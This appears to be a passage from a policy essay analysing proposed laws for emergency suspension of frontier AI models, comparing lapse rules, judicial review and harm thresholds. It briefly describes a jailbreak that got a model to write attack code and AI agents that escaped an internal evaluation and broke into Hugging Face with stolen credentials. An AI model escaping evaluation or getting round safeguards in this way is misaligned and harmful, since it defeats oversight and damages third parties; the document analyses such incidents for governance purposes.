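Outside researchers found the June bypass, and the bill excludes their findings if their work counts as structured testing. A hobbyist experimenting with the public product might fall outside that exclusion, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as work in a controlled environment. Even then, the model hasn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody has been harmed. The Secretary would have to argue that a model writing attack code for a stranger is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill's wording might allow that reading, but then almost any successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. The Secretary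 would probably have to wait until a criminal used the bypass to do $100 million of damage.

The July case is closer. OpenAI's agents got out of an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Anadolu Agency reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. It suggests that the bill might not have applied because the episode began in a test. But the episode ended on another company's servers, which were not part of a controlled environment, so it could also count as having happened "outside" structured testing.

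The second reading makes more sense. The exemption presumably exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour safely, and an attack on an outside company isn't safe. But OpenAI could argue there was no unintended goal. It said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", as Broadband Breakfast notes, so perhaps only the target was unintended.

Another problem is that the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned $500 million from it the year before. One of the two models in the July attack was still in internal testing. If "technology" means an individual model, that one fails both tests, and a model released this year fails the revenue test however popular it is. The newly released Fable 5 would have failed it too. This is a strange gap in a bill about the newest and most capable systems. The sponsors may have meant a company's whole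 line of models, and the Secretary could clarify this when updating the definitions by rule, as the bill requires every year.

The timing may explain part of the mismatch. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Lieu calling the bill an urgent answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But the draft on his website is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so whoever wrote the testing exemption presumably didn't have this case in mind.

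The best argument for an open-ended order is that it could prevent a catastrophe nobody can undo. The bill's late trigger also fits poorly with that argument, because the Secretary must wait for an incident before issuing an order. But an order that follows a real incident is less likely to be a false alarm than one based on a forecast, which makes a long suspension somewhat easier to defend.

### The pressure to review

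The main objection to an order with no end date is that nobody has to look at it again. Officials will be blamed if they lift the order and the model then causes harm, but they are unlikely to be blamed for leaving it in place, even if the model was harmless all along. In the earlier example, a suspension costing $200 million a month would have cost $2 billion after ten months, and nobody would have had to check whether the 5% estimate was right. The worry about overworked offices applies here too, because an office too busy to finish a review on time may also be too busy to answer a petition within five days, and the model would stay suspended in the meantime.

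The best defense of this view is that a company can challenge the order in court. Any company the bill covers can afford good lawyers, and the D.C. Circuit could demand reasons that the Secretary never gave the company. But courts normally judge an agency's decision on the evidence the agency had at the time, so an order that was reasonable in the first week could survive review and still be unnecessary six months later.

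A supporter could also point out that the order must be proportionate to the "immediacy" of the incident. Immediacy fades, so a developer could later argue that a total shutdown has become excessive. But the requirement applies when the Secretary makes the order, and the text doesn't require anyone to reassess whether the order is still proportionate.

The report to Congress adds some political pressure, but probably not much, because the bill requires only one report per order. If it arrives in the first week, members can't use it to judge whether the suspension is still needed in the sixth month.

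Commercial pressure might be enough to get an order lifted, as it may have been in June, since every company under this bill would be large enough to get officials' attention. But an open-ended order also gives those officials a strong bargaining position. Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to cooperate on protocols for future ones, which goes well beyond fixing a particular bypass. That promise may have been sensible, but a company whose main product is offline would also find it hard to refuse an unreasonable demand.

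Congress could answer much of the objection without letting orders lapse. It could require officials to review each order every 30 days and explain in writing why it should continue, and let the company return to court whenever a review was late or unconvincing. The model would stay suspended in the meantime.

### California's version and the SAFE AI Act outline

California's proposal would at least specify when officials could order a shutdown. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. That condition could be hard to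 apply. For example, the two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act in June or only asked for more time.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu's account, describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. State officials could therefore act before an incident, and a serious bypass found by outside researchers might be enough. "Compelling" suggests a high standard of proof, but the word comes from a news summary, and legislators would still have to define the standard in a bill.

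The order would take effect at once and stay in force during judicial review, although the developer could ask a court to halt it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to rescind a shutdown once the imminent danger had passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. None of these three accounts mentions a fixed time limit. A developer could at least argue in court that the danger had passed, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act gives it no such condition to cite. But the officials who issued the order would presumably be the first to decide this, so they would still have an incentive to wait.

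The state report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It calls for independent bodies to test companies' shutdown procedures regularly.

The recommendations have no legal force, and California can't yet order such a shutdown. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation, but CalMatters doesn't quote him on the shutdown power.

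A day after Newsom's announcement, three members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline can't settle how long an emergency order would last, because that depends on the exact wording of a finished bill.

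The AI Kill Switch Act is further along but still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3; otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger by then because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority. Lau and colleagues report that Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and the Democrat George Whitesides.

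The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches but calls the timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Trump could veto a bill, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

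## The view that an order should lapse unless it is renewed on new findings

If a law requires officials to review an order every 30 days but lets the order stand when they skip a review, the developer has to sue to enforce the requirement while its model is offline. Supporters of automatic lapse would instead have the order end on a set date unless officials had reviewed it and explained in writing why it should continue.

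### Why delay should cost the government

Officials decide when to issue an order, how many people work on the case and when to book an outside laboratory. A developer can hand over records and answer questions promptly, but it can't make a government office work faster. Under an open-ended order, the developer still bears the burden of every week the review takes. A lapse rule shifts some of that burden to the officials, who chose to act and can usually do the most to finish the review.

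The rule also limits how far officials can go on weak evidence. If the agency in the water-plant example had proposed on the Monday night to ban the model for a year, based on three successes in ten attempts, few people would have agreed. An open-ended order can produce the same ban without anyone proposing it because, without an end date, no one has to ask whether the evidence justifies another month.

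A lapse rule can't ensure that officials have good grounds for renewing an order. An official whose tests are half-finished on the last day still risks blame for letting the model return, and may sign whatever document keeps it suspended. The rule's value therefore depends on what findings it requires for renewal.

### What the Secretary has to find

The emergency power is in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The July version is still the only full text. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither that article nor Lau and colleagues mention any change to section 8, though the new text could still contain one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,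 2026) reports that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December; Democrats have since won the House.

Both stages require an imminent catastrophic risk, but this requirement is weaker than it sounds because the bill doesn't say how many days away an "imminent" risk can be or how probable a "material" risk must be. The Secretary could plausibly act on a 1% chance of an attack that would kill thousands of people.

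The definition excludes some risks, and one exclusion would have mattered in June. It applies to a model's output if people can find substantially the same information in "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore defend itself by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.

Anthropic's tests showing that weaker models could match Fable 5 would still have been central to a hearing, but might not have been enough. Anthropic could have relied on the separate rule that help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", since anyone can use Kimi K2.7. The Secretary could have replied that Congress would be unlikely to single out foundation models in the exclusion if it wanted their help to count as public. The Secretary's reading has a practical advantage, because without it two developers with equally dangerous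 models could each cite the other's model, and the government could suspend neither.

The emergency section's conditions for issuing an order don't include a model's benefits, whereas an independent verification organisation assessing a large developer must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. When deciding how broad to make an order, the Secretary could consider the cyber defenders who would lose access to Mythos, but wouldn't have to.

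### The first 45 days

The bill sets no standard of proof for the preliminary determination behind a provisional order, so a reasonable suspicion might be enough. But the Secretary's order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the conduct or circumstances that create the danger, along with its preliminary basis. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how. Anthropic says Lutnick's June letter included none of this information.

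The bill normally requires notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but it sets no minimum time for either. The officials who spent a Friday afternoon asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 could argue that their phone calls met the requirement. A Secretary who skips this step because the danger is too close must promptly offer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. The 45 days run from service in both cases.

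Because a provisional order can end seven days after the hearing decision, officials who want more time for tests have an odd incentive to hold the hearing late. Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decides it on day 12. The order would then end on day 19, two days before the laboratory in the water-plant example reports. If the Secretary instead waited until day 31 to decide, as the bill allows, the order would last until day 38.

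A developer that doesn't ask for a hearing within ten days gives up its only guaranteed chance to see the evidence. The Secretary can then issue a final order as soon as the written finding is ready. A developer might accept this because a final order would let it go to court sooner, but the Secretary has no duty to issue the order early.

Secrecy could be a problem in this period. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the public might first hear of the suspension from the developer or its customers.

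Courts have no role at this stage either, apart from the constitutional exception, because the bill allows ordinary review of a provisional order only after a final order has replaced it. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for six weeks on a thin suspicion, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. The lapse would then protect the Secretary as well as the developer. The ban on repeat orders limits the damage, since the Secretary could do this only once on the same facts.

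### The final order and the fresh finding

For a final order, the Secretary must write down the factual basis for the finding and the main reasons. The finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and publishing none means less work. This is a poor incentive in a law about how dangerous a particular model is, and Congress could remove it by setting a deadline for publishing the first methods.

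The Secretary can make the finding without anyone else's agreement. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, but can ignore the advice. The Secretary also chooses the officer who runs the hearing. So the person who ordered the suspension decides whether the evidence for it is adequate, and then whether to extend it.

One provisional order and one final order can together keep a model off for almost 135 days before the Secretary has to make a fresh finding to renew the suspension. If the June order had followed this timetable, Lutnick could have issued a final order as late as July 26, and Fable 5 could have stayed off until October 24. One renewal would have extended that to January 22, 2027. But officials could rely on their first impression for only the first 45 days, because the final order needs its own finding.

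A renewal rests on the facts at the time of renewal, so the Secretary needs a new finding but not new evidence. A jailbreak that worked in July can support another 90 days if it still works in October. Somebody has to check, though, because by then the developer may have retrained the model, or the owners of the water plants may have replaced the vulnerable controllers.

Officials must do more to renew an order on new findings than to renew it by notice alone. American presidents continue national emergencies by publishing a notice each year, and some have lasted for decades. Officials could still copy the last finding and change the date. The bill makes this harder by requiring them to publish every renewal and by letting the developer challenge each one in court as a new final order.

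The bill guarantees the developer a hearing only on the provisional order. At that hearing, the developer has access to the Secretary's evidence, and the Secretary bears the burden of proof. Four months later, the developer can apply to have the order lifted and get an answer in 14 days, but the bill doesn't assign the burden of proof for that application or guarantee access to updated evidence. After one refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject further applications unless they rest largely on new facts. A developer might therefore have to argue against a third or fourth renewal without seeing the tests behind it. Allowing a hearing at each renewal would fix this but create more work for officials.

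The rules for lifting an order are stronger, because the order must end once the imminent risk does, even if the developer hasn't met every condition. In June Anthropic ended up promising to cooperate on future models. A Secretary acting under this bill could ask for such a promise but couldn't keep a safe model offline until the developer made it. Officials would also have to restore any part of a model's service that no longer posed the risk.

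### If the hearing is late

Section 8 does not end the order if the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline for deciding the hearing. A developer that requests a hearing on the day it receives the order should have a decision by day 30, but the Secretary could decide on day 44 and issue a valid final order the same day. The government would face no consequ
for the two-week delay, and the developer would have no ordinary way to challenge the order during that time.

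If the Secretary hasn't decided the hearing by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can't issue a final one. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding before it ends. After that, the Secretary would have to begin again with another provisional order.

That new order would need "materially different" facts, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. A new jailbreak would surely qualify, while a report from a second laboratory that repeats the first one's results probably wouldn't.

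It can be hard to decide whether stronger evidence of the same danger counts as a new finding. Suppose the laboratory in the water-plant example needs 60 days instead of three weeks to confirm that the attack code works on a real plant, and the order lapses on day 45. The Secretary would argue that the first order rested on three plausible-looking answers and the second rests on working code. The developer would reply that the jailbreak, the model and the code have not changed. The Secretary seems to have the better argument, because officials did not know in the first week that the code worked, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Even if the Secretary wins, the model will have been back online for 15 days.

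Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. Without this rule, a lapse might have little effect, since the Commerce Department could let an order expire and send an export-control letter the next day.

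The rule may not cover every such letter. It applies if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for an action, and Lutnick's June letter reportedly cited the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models. Officials could give that reason without mentioning catastrophe. A judge would then have to work out why they had really acted, perhaps from evidence that only the government holds.

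### What a court could do about a final order

Once the developer challenges a final order, the district court must set a schedule within ten days. Either side has 30 days to appeal the judgment, and both the district court and the appeals court must give the case priority over others.

Filing the suit doesn't pause the order. American judges can usually pause a government action during a case if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Under the bill, a judge could pause a final order only after determining that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the developer would almost have to win its case to get temporary relief.

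The standard of review favours the Secretary. A judge deciding whether an order is arbitrary asks whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the model is in fact dangerous. A careful written finding would probably survive even if it were based on disputed tests. An appeal could also last longer than the 90 days, and the judges might then be reviewing an order that had already expired or been replaced by a renewal.

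Secret evidence would be a problem earlier, at the hearing. The bill lets the Secretary redact parts of a published order and send Congress a classified annex, but an official who wanted to rely on secret evidence, such as an intercepted message, would have to show it to the developer or leave it out of the reasons for the order.

### The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit

A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a shorter limit soon after Fable 5 came back. It argues that emergency action against a widely used commercial product should require substantial evidence from the start, and it borrows from the written findings and notices to Congress in sanctions and foreign-investment law.

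| | FRONTIER Act | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Written finding | Before the final order | Before the first order |
| First order lasts | Up to 45 days | 30 days |
| To extend it | A final order, then a new finding every 90 days | New evidence |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 48 hours |

The two renewal rules sound similar but could produce opposite results. Suppose officials have excellent evidence on the first day, including working attack code and a full set of test results, and after 30 days the developer has fixed nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could confirm that the attack still works and make the finding again. Under the Atlantic Council's rule, officials would need new evidence, but they would have already used their best. A stronger original case might therefore make the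 order harder to renew, and officials who understood this might hold some evidence back for later.

Read generously, "new evidence" would include a repeat test on day 29, and the two rules would then have nearly the same effect. If Congress adopted the proposal, it would do better to require new findings and state that a fresh test of an old flaw can support a new finding.

The trigger is a larger difference, because "broad, ongoing harm" means that somebody is already suffering. Nobody reported an attack that used the June bypass, so officials probably couldn't have suspended Fable 5 under this trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act also makes the government wait for an incident, though that incident could be quite small. Waiting for harm makes false alarms rarer, but it is much harder to defend for a biological weapon, where the first harm could be the catastrophe.

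The Atlantic Council has the better idea about who should make the finding. It would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, carry out safety reviews, and let BIS, the export-control bureau, enforce restrictions only if they were based on a written finding from CAISI. Officials who wanted a model off the market would then have to persuade a separate group of testers. In June, Kessler described assessment as CAISI's job, but the public had no way to learn what CAISI had concluded. Requiring a written finding would at least have settled whether CAISI had made one.

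The commentary also calls for the government to publish its criteria in advance, including how severe a flaw must be to count as a national-security emergency and how a company can appeal. It acknowledges two problems with giving CAISI this role: the office is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and companies may stop sharing information if what they volunteer can lead to a suspension. Underfunding matters more under a lapse rule, because if CAISI can't finish its tests in 30 days, orders that should have stayed in force will lapse.

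### When a dangerous model returns by default

The most serious objection to automatic lapse is that a suspended model could return to use because the testers were ill, the laboratory had a backlog or a hearing officer missed a date, none of which makes the model safer.

Some lawmakers accept a similar default for models awaiting release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government doesn't finish in time, the bill would let the developer deploy the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a default is harder to accept for a suspended model, because officials were already worried enough to switch it off, whereas most models awaiting routine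 review have raised no particular alarm.

How much harder depends on why orders lapse. Suppose officials suspend models after 100 separate alarms, of which 40 are genuine. A well-staffed office confirms 38 of the genuine alarms in time, misses 2, and lets the order lapse in 48 of the 60 false alarms. Of the 50 models that come back, 2 (4%) are dangerous.

Now suppose the office is so overloaded that it never opens half the files. All 50 of those orders lapse, including 20 on dangerous models. The office reviews the other half as accurately as before and lets another 25 orders lapse, 1 of them by mistake. This time 75 models return to use, and 21 of them (28%) are dangerous.

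In the earlier example, a month's suspension cost $200 million and an attack would have done $10 billion in damage. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of leading to such an attack in the next month. When the well-staffed office lets an order lapse, the expected loss from the model's return is $40 million, far less than the cost of another month's suspension. When the overloaded office does so, the expected loss is $280 million, and the model should have stayed suspended. The numbers are invented, but they show that a lapse is reassuring only when officials have reviewed the case. A legislature that wants automatic lapse therefore has to fund the reviewers too. The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's post but appropriates no money for it.

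Some features of the bill soften the objection. When an order lapses, the developer may bring the model back but doesn't have to, and a cautious company might wait for the test results. The Secretary can issue a new order if new facts support one. The Secretary can also write a narrower final order at the deadline if the evidence supports only that, for example one that restores the model but keeps it from running code on outside computers.

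The bill does not prevent a developer from stalling. Section 8 has no tolling rule to pause the 45-day clock and gives the Secretary no power to demand a developer's records, so a company could delay until the 45 days run out. If Congress added tolling, it should probably exclude the government's own delays, even understandable ones, or the developer would again bear the consequences of them.

Congress could also let an order lapse in steps. The full suspension might end on day 45, while a lighter restriction, such as a required filter, stayed in place for another month so that officials could finish their tests. Customers would regain most of the model's functions, and a late laboratory report would do less harm. The lighter restriction would need a firm end date, since officials would feel less pressure to finish testing with a filter in place.

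## The view that a judge should decide first, or that no new power is needed

Under a lapse rule, officials can still switch a model off for weeks before anyone outside their department looks at the evidence. Anthropic has proposed that the government should first have to persuade a federal judge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against any government-mandated kill switch.

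### What Anthropic's draft provides

Anthropic shared a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, with a few congressional offices in autumn 2026, and Politico reported on it on October 16. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November 5 note from the law firm Baker Botts, still calls it an early, private draft.

The process starts with outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that an evaluator who finds an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. An evaluator who sees something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could arguably wait until the end to report it.

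The Secretary of Commerce would then have to approve a request in writing and take it to the federal district court in Washington. A judge there could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. As reported, that list leaves out chemical weapons, so a jailbreak that produced a recipe for nerve gas wouldn't count. No other federal agency or officer could halt a model.

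The fullest account of the judge's role comes from a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints his comments. According to Calvin, the Secretary would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not defer to that explanation and would decide independently whether the danger was real and whether a milder step would do. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer and others. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a judge would mostly ask whether the Secretary had reasoned sensibly.

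None of the published accounts mentions a deadline for the judge's ruling or an end date for the suspension. If the bill sets neither, the ordinary rules of the federal courts would presumably apply. A preliminary injunction (a court order issued before a case is decided) usually lasts until the case ends, which can take more than a year, so a model could be suspended for that long even under a law that made suspension hard to obtain. The developer could ask the judge to lift the injunction if the facts changed.

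### The case for asking a judge first

A shutdown harms the developer immediately, and a later ruling can't undo all of the harm. A private company that gets an emergency order against a rival normally has to post a bond to cover the rival's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt from that rule, so a developer that eventually won its case would probably never recover its lost sales. If a judge decides first, fewer developers lose sales to a mistaken shutdown.

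A judge also has no dispute with the developer. The officials who assessed the danger in June worked for an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, argued that the government was punishing the company for keeping limits on military use of its models. Raul had signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a federal judge did pause the label that same week.

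Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks this kind of history could justify a weaker shutdown power even to someone who takes safety seriously. He argues that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse emergency and rule-making powers more easily than the rest of a safety law. Officials can also abuse such a power without issuing an order. In June they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and a developer will feel less threatened by such a call if officials would need a judge's approval to suspend the model.

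The protection may have a large gap, though. Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the bill wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. The ban on action by "other" agencies wouldn't obviously stop the Commerce Department from using its own export-control office, as it did to suspend Fable 5. If it can still do so, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter instead. The FRONTIER Act's limit on other catastrophic-risk restrictions handles this better.

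### Calvin's criticism and Cimino's reply

Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is today. The Secretary would have to prove an imminent catastrophe and rule out every alternative, and the judge would then weigh the harm to the developer without being instructed to weigh anything against it.

Judges ordinarily consider the harm to both sides and the public interest before granting an injunction, so counting the developer's losses is normal. Anthropic could also say that the risk to the public is already accounted for, since the judge reaches this step only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. But the size of that risk still matters. In the earlier example, a month's suspension cost $200 million and avoided an expected loss of $500 million. If the statute mentions only the developer's losses, the judge may give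 them too much weight.

Calvin also objects that the draft would stop states from suspending models, even to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. Because other federal agencies would be barred too, any suspension would depend on one Secretary's willingness to go to court. A judge can restrain an overeager Secretary but can't do much if the Secretary never files a case, which is a serious weakness under a president who has called the danger a hoax.

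thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints Cimino's reply. He writes that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and to apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is open to abuse. He accepts that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He doesn't defend the particular clauses that Calvin attacked, and he says the discussion should continue.

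Cimino also says Anthropic will revise the section on state law to make clear that states could regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. That would let California require a working off switch, but not necessarily order anyone to use it.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace hazards. He argues that a factory accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to reverse, so the government should take the model down first and argue about it later. The same argument from irreversible harm supports an open-ended order, but Mowshowitz pairs it with a quick challenge in court.

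### How fast a judge can act

In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, after hearing from only one side. That side must provide a sworn statement of specific facts clearly showing that irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also describe in writing any attempt to notify the other side and explain why the judge shouldn't wait. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice.

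On June 12, officials met in the morning and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so a judge could plausibly have ruled that evening. Amodei was on the phone by early afternoon, so Anthropic's lawyers could probably have joined a hearing too. The government might have had more trouble preparing its case, because somebody would have had to swear to what Amazon's technique could do, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence that day. The AEGIS draft would also have required the Secretary to explain in detail why no milder measure would work.

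The draft's standard of evidence could therefore cause more delay than the need for a judge's approval. Judges approve search warrants over the phone, on the police's evidence alone, partly because the police need only show probable cause, which is well short of proof. In the water-plant example, a judge who could act on reasonable suspicion might suspend the model on the Monday night, but one who had to find that a catastrophe was imminent and that nothing else would prevent it would probably refuse, and the model would keep running while the laboratory worked.

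Cimino's comparison suggests that Anthropic might accept the faster version. Mowshowitz points out that section 13 of the workplace-safety statute lets the Secretary of Labor get a restraining order without notice, which he calls the take-it-down-first plan "with a fig leaf". If the AEGIS Act spelled out the same procedure, with a lower standard for the first few days, most of the objection about speed would disappear. The dispute with supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then be mainly about whether a judge must sign the first order and how long it can last. The workplace statute also guards against official inaction by letting an endangered employee sue a Secretary of Labor who arbitrarily refuses to go to court. The accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no similar provision.

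The supply-chain case shows how fast a court can move in an AI dispute. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on Tuesday, March 24, and granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction two days later, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But she was deciding whether officials had acted lawfully, which is a judge's usual work. Whether a jailbreak gives attackers something new is a technical question, and it may still be unanswered when a judge has to rule.

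Judges often decide technical disputes, such as those over drug patents, but they usually have months and expert witnesses on both sides. A judge who had to decide in one evening would depend heavily on whoever had examined the model. But the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director, who aren't engineers either, relied on the NSA for the June decision, and a judge could read a sworn statement from the same agency. A judge would at least be used to asking the other side to respond.

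The quality of the outside evaluator matters more. Cimino says an independent evaluator's assessment would back the department's request. If the bill makes that a condition, a warning from a company like Amazon wouldn't be enough by itself. The developer would pick the evaluator, which Mowshowitz expects to be the government's only source of information inside the company. Bullock says that without government licensing, evaluators will compete to be cheap and undemanding. In its June proposals, Anthropic warned about "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Cimino says the company is still considering the options.

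Anthropic's defense of the slower route is somewhat ironic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

### Where the threshold came from

Critics also object that Anthropic, a company the law would regulate, wrote the test for when the government may stop it. The numbers in that test did not originate with Anthropic, however. Business Today notes that the draft mirrors California's SB 53, the law firm Akerman describes the same figures in Illinois's SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act uses a similar threshold.

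But in California's law, the number mostly determines which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose, so a high threshold means that companies write less about smaller dangers. In a suspension law, the same number determines how much danger the government must tolerate. Under the AEGIS draft, the Secretary would have no grounds to suspend a model over an attack likely to kill 30 people, however strong the evidence.

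Mowshowitz, citing the Hugging Face break-in, says the threshold wouldn't be met without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That overstates the problem, because the draft requires an imminent *risk* of such harm, not the harm itself. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale, but this leaves open whether any came close. The Secretary could have argued in July that agents able to break into one company might soon do far worse. A judge who gave the Secretary no deference might well have found that argument too speculative.

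Anthropic's influence on legislation may go beyond its own draft. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report, links the delay of a bipartisan Senate bill to disagreements with the company, apparently over continuing injunction powers for the Commerce Department. Which side Anthropic took isn't clear from this account. Cimino has since said it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

### How Anthropic's position has moved

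In its earlier proposals, Anthropic was more open to the government acting before a court ruled. On June 10, two days before the order against Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as wanting unsafe releases "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set out several ways to do this. An agency might impose remedies directly or have to sue for them. For imminent catastrophic risks, the framework suggested either fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional remedies, "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". The second option is a form of automatic lapse that depends on a judge's approval rather than a fresh finding by the Secretary. It would let officials act on the first evening and still guarantee a neutral decision soon afterwards. The October draft doesn't appear to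 use it, and it is hard to see why.

On November 30 Amodei published another outline. The table compares the three.

| | June framework | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A judge, at the Commerce Secretary's request | The government |
| Main ground | An assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or the required assessment is missing or inadequate | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | The model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |
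| State law | Congress may override it only with a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides some of it | States may go further than federal law |

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the November outline would let the government block both training and deployment, with testing done by government agencies or licensed outside bodies. The outline answers some of the criticism from October, especially on licensing and state law. It also replaces proof of an imminent disaster with limits that evaluators could measure in advance. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a judge would still have to approve a block, but if so, these limits should make the judge's task easier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's critics still consider the plan too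 weak, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

OpenAI's June blueprint mostly addresses the stage before release. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws. Its main check is the pre-release CAISI evaluation, which has the missed-deadline problem. That evaluation could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it would not help if someone found a jailbreak three days after launch.

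### The case against a shutdown mandate

In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published in Reason a week after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Thierer argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He thinks it is far more likely to misuse the law or cause problems nobody foresaw. The Hugging Face attack partly supports the first point, because OpenAI disclosed its part only after the break-in, when an order could have prevented only a repeat. The point is weaker for a jailbreak like the one in June, where the danger would have continued for as long as the model stayed online.

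He also fears that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements and stopping there instead of competing to be safer. That could happen with the bill's requirement that companies build shutdown controls. The objection is less convincing against the emergency power, because meeting a set list of requirements does not protect a developer from suspension. Fear of an order could push a developer to do more than the law requires.

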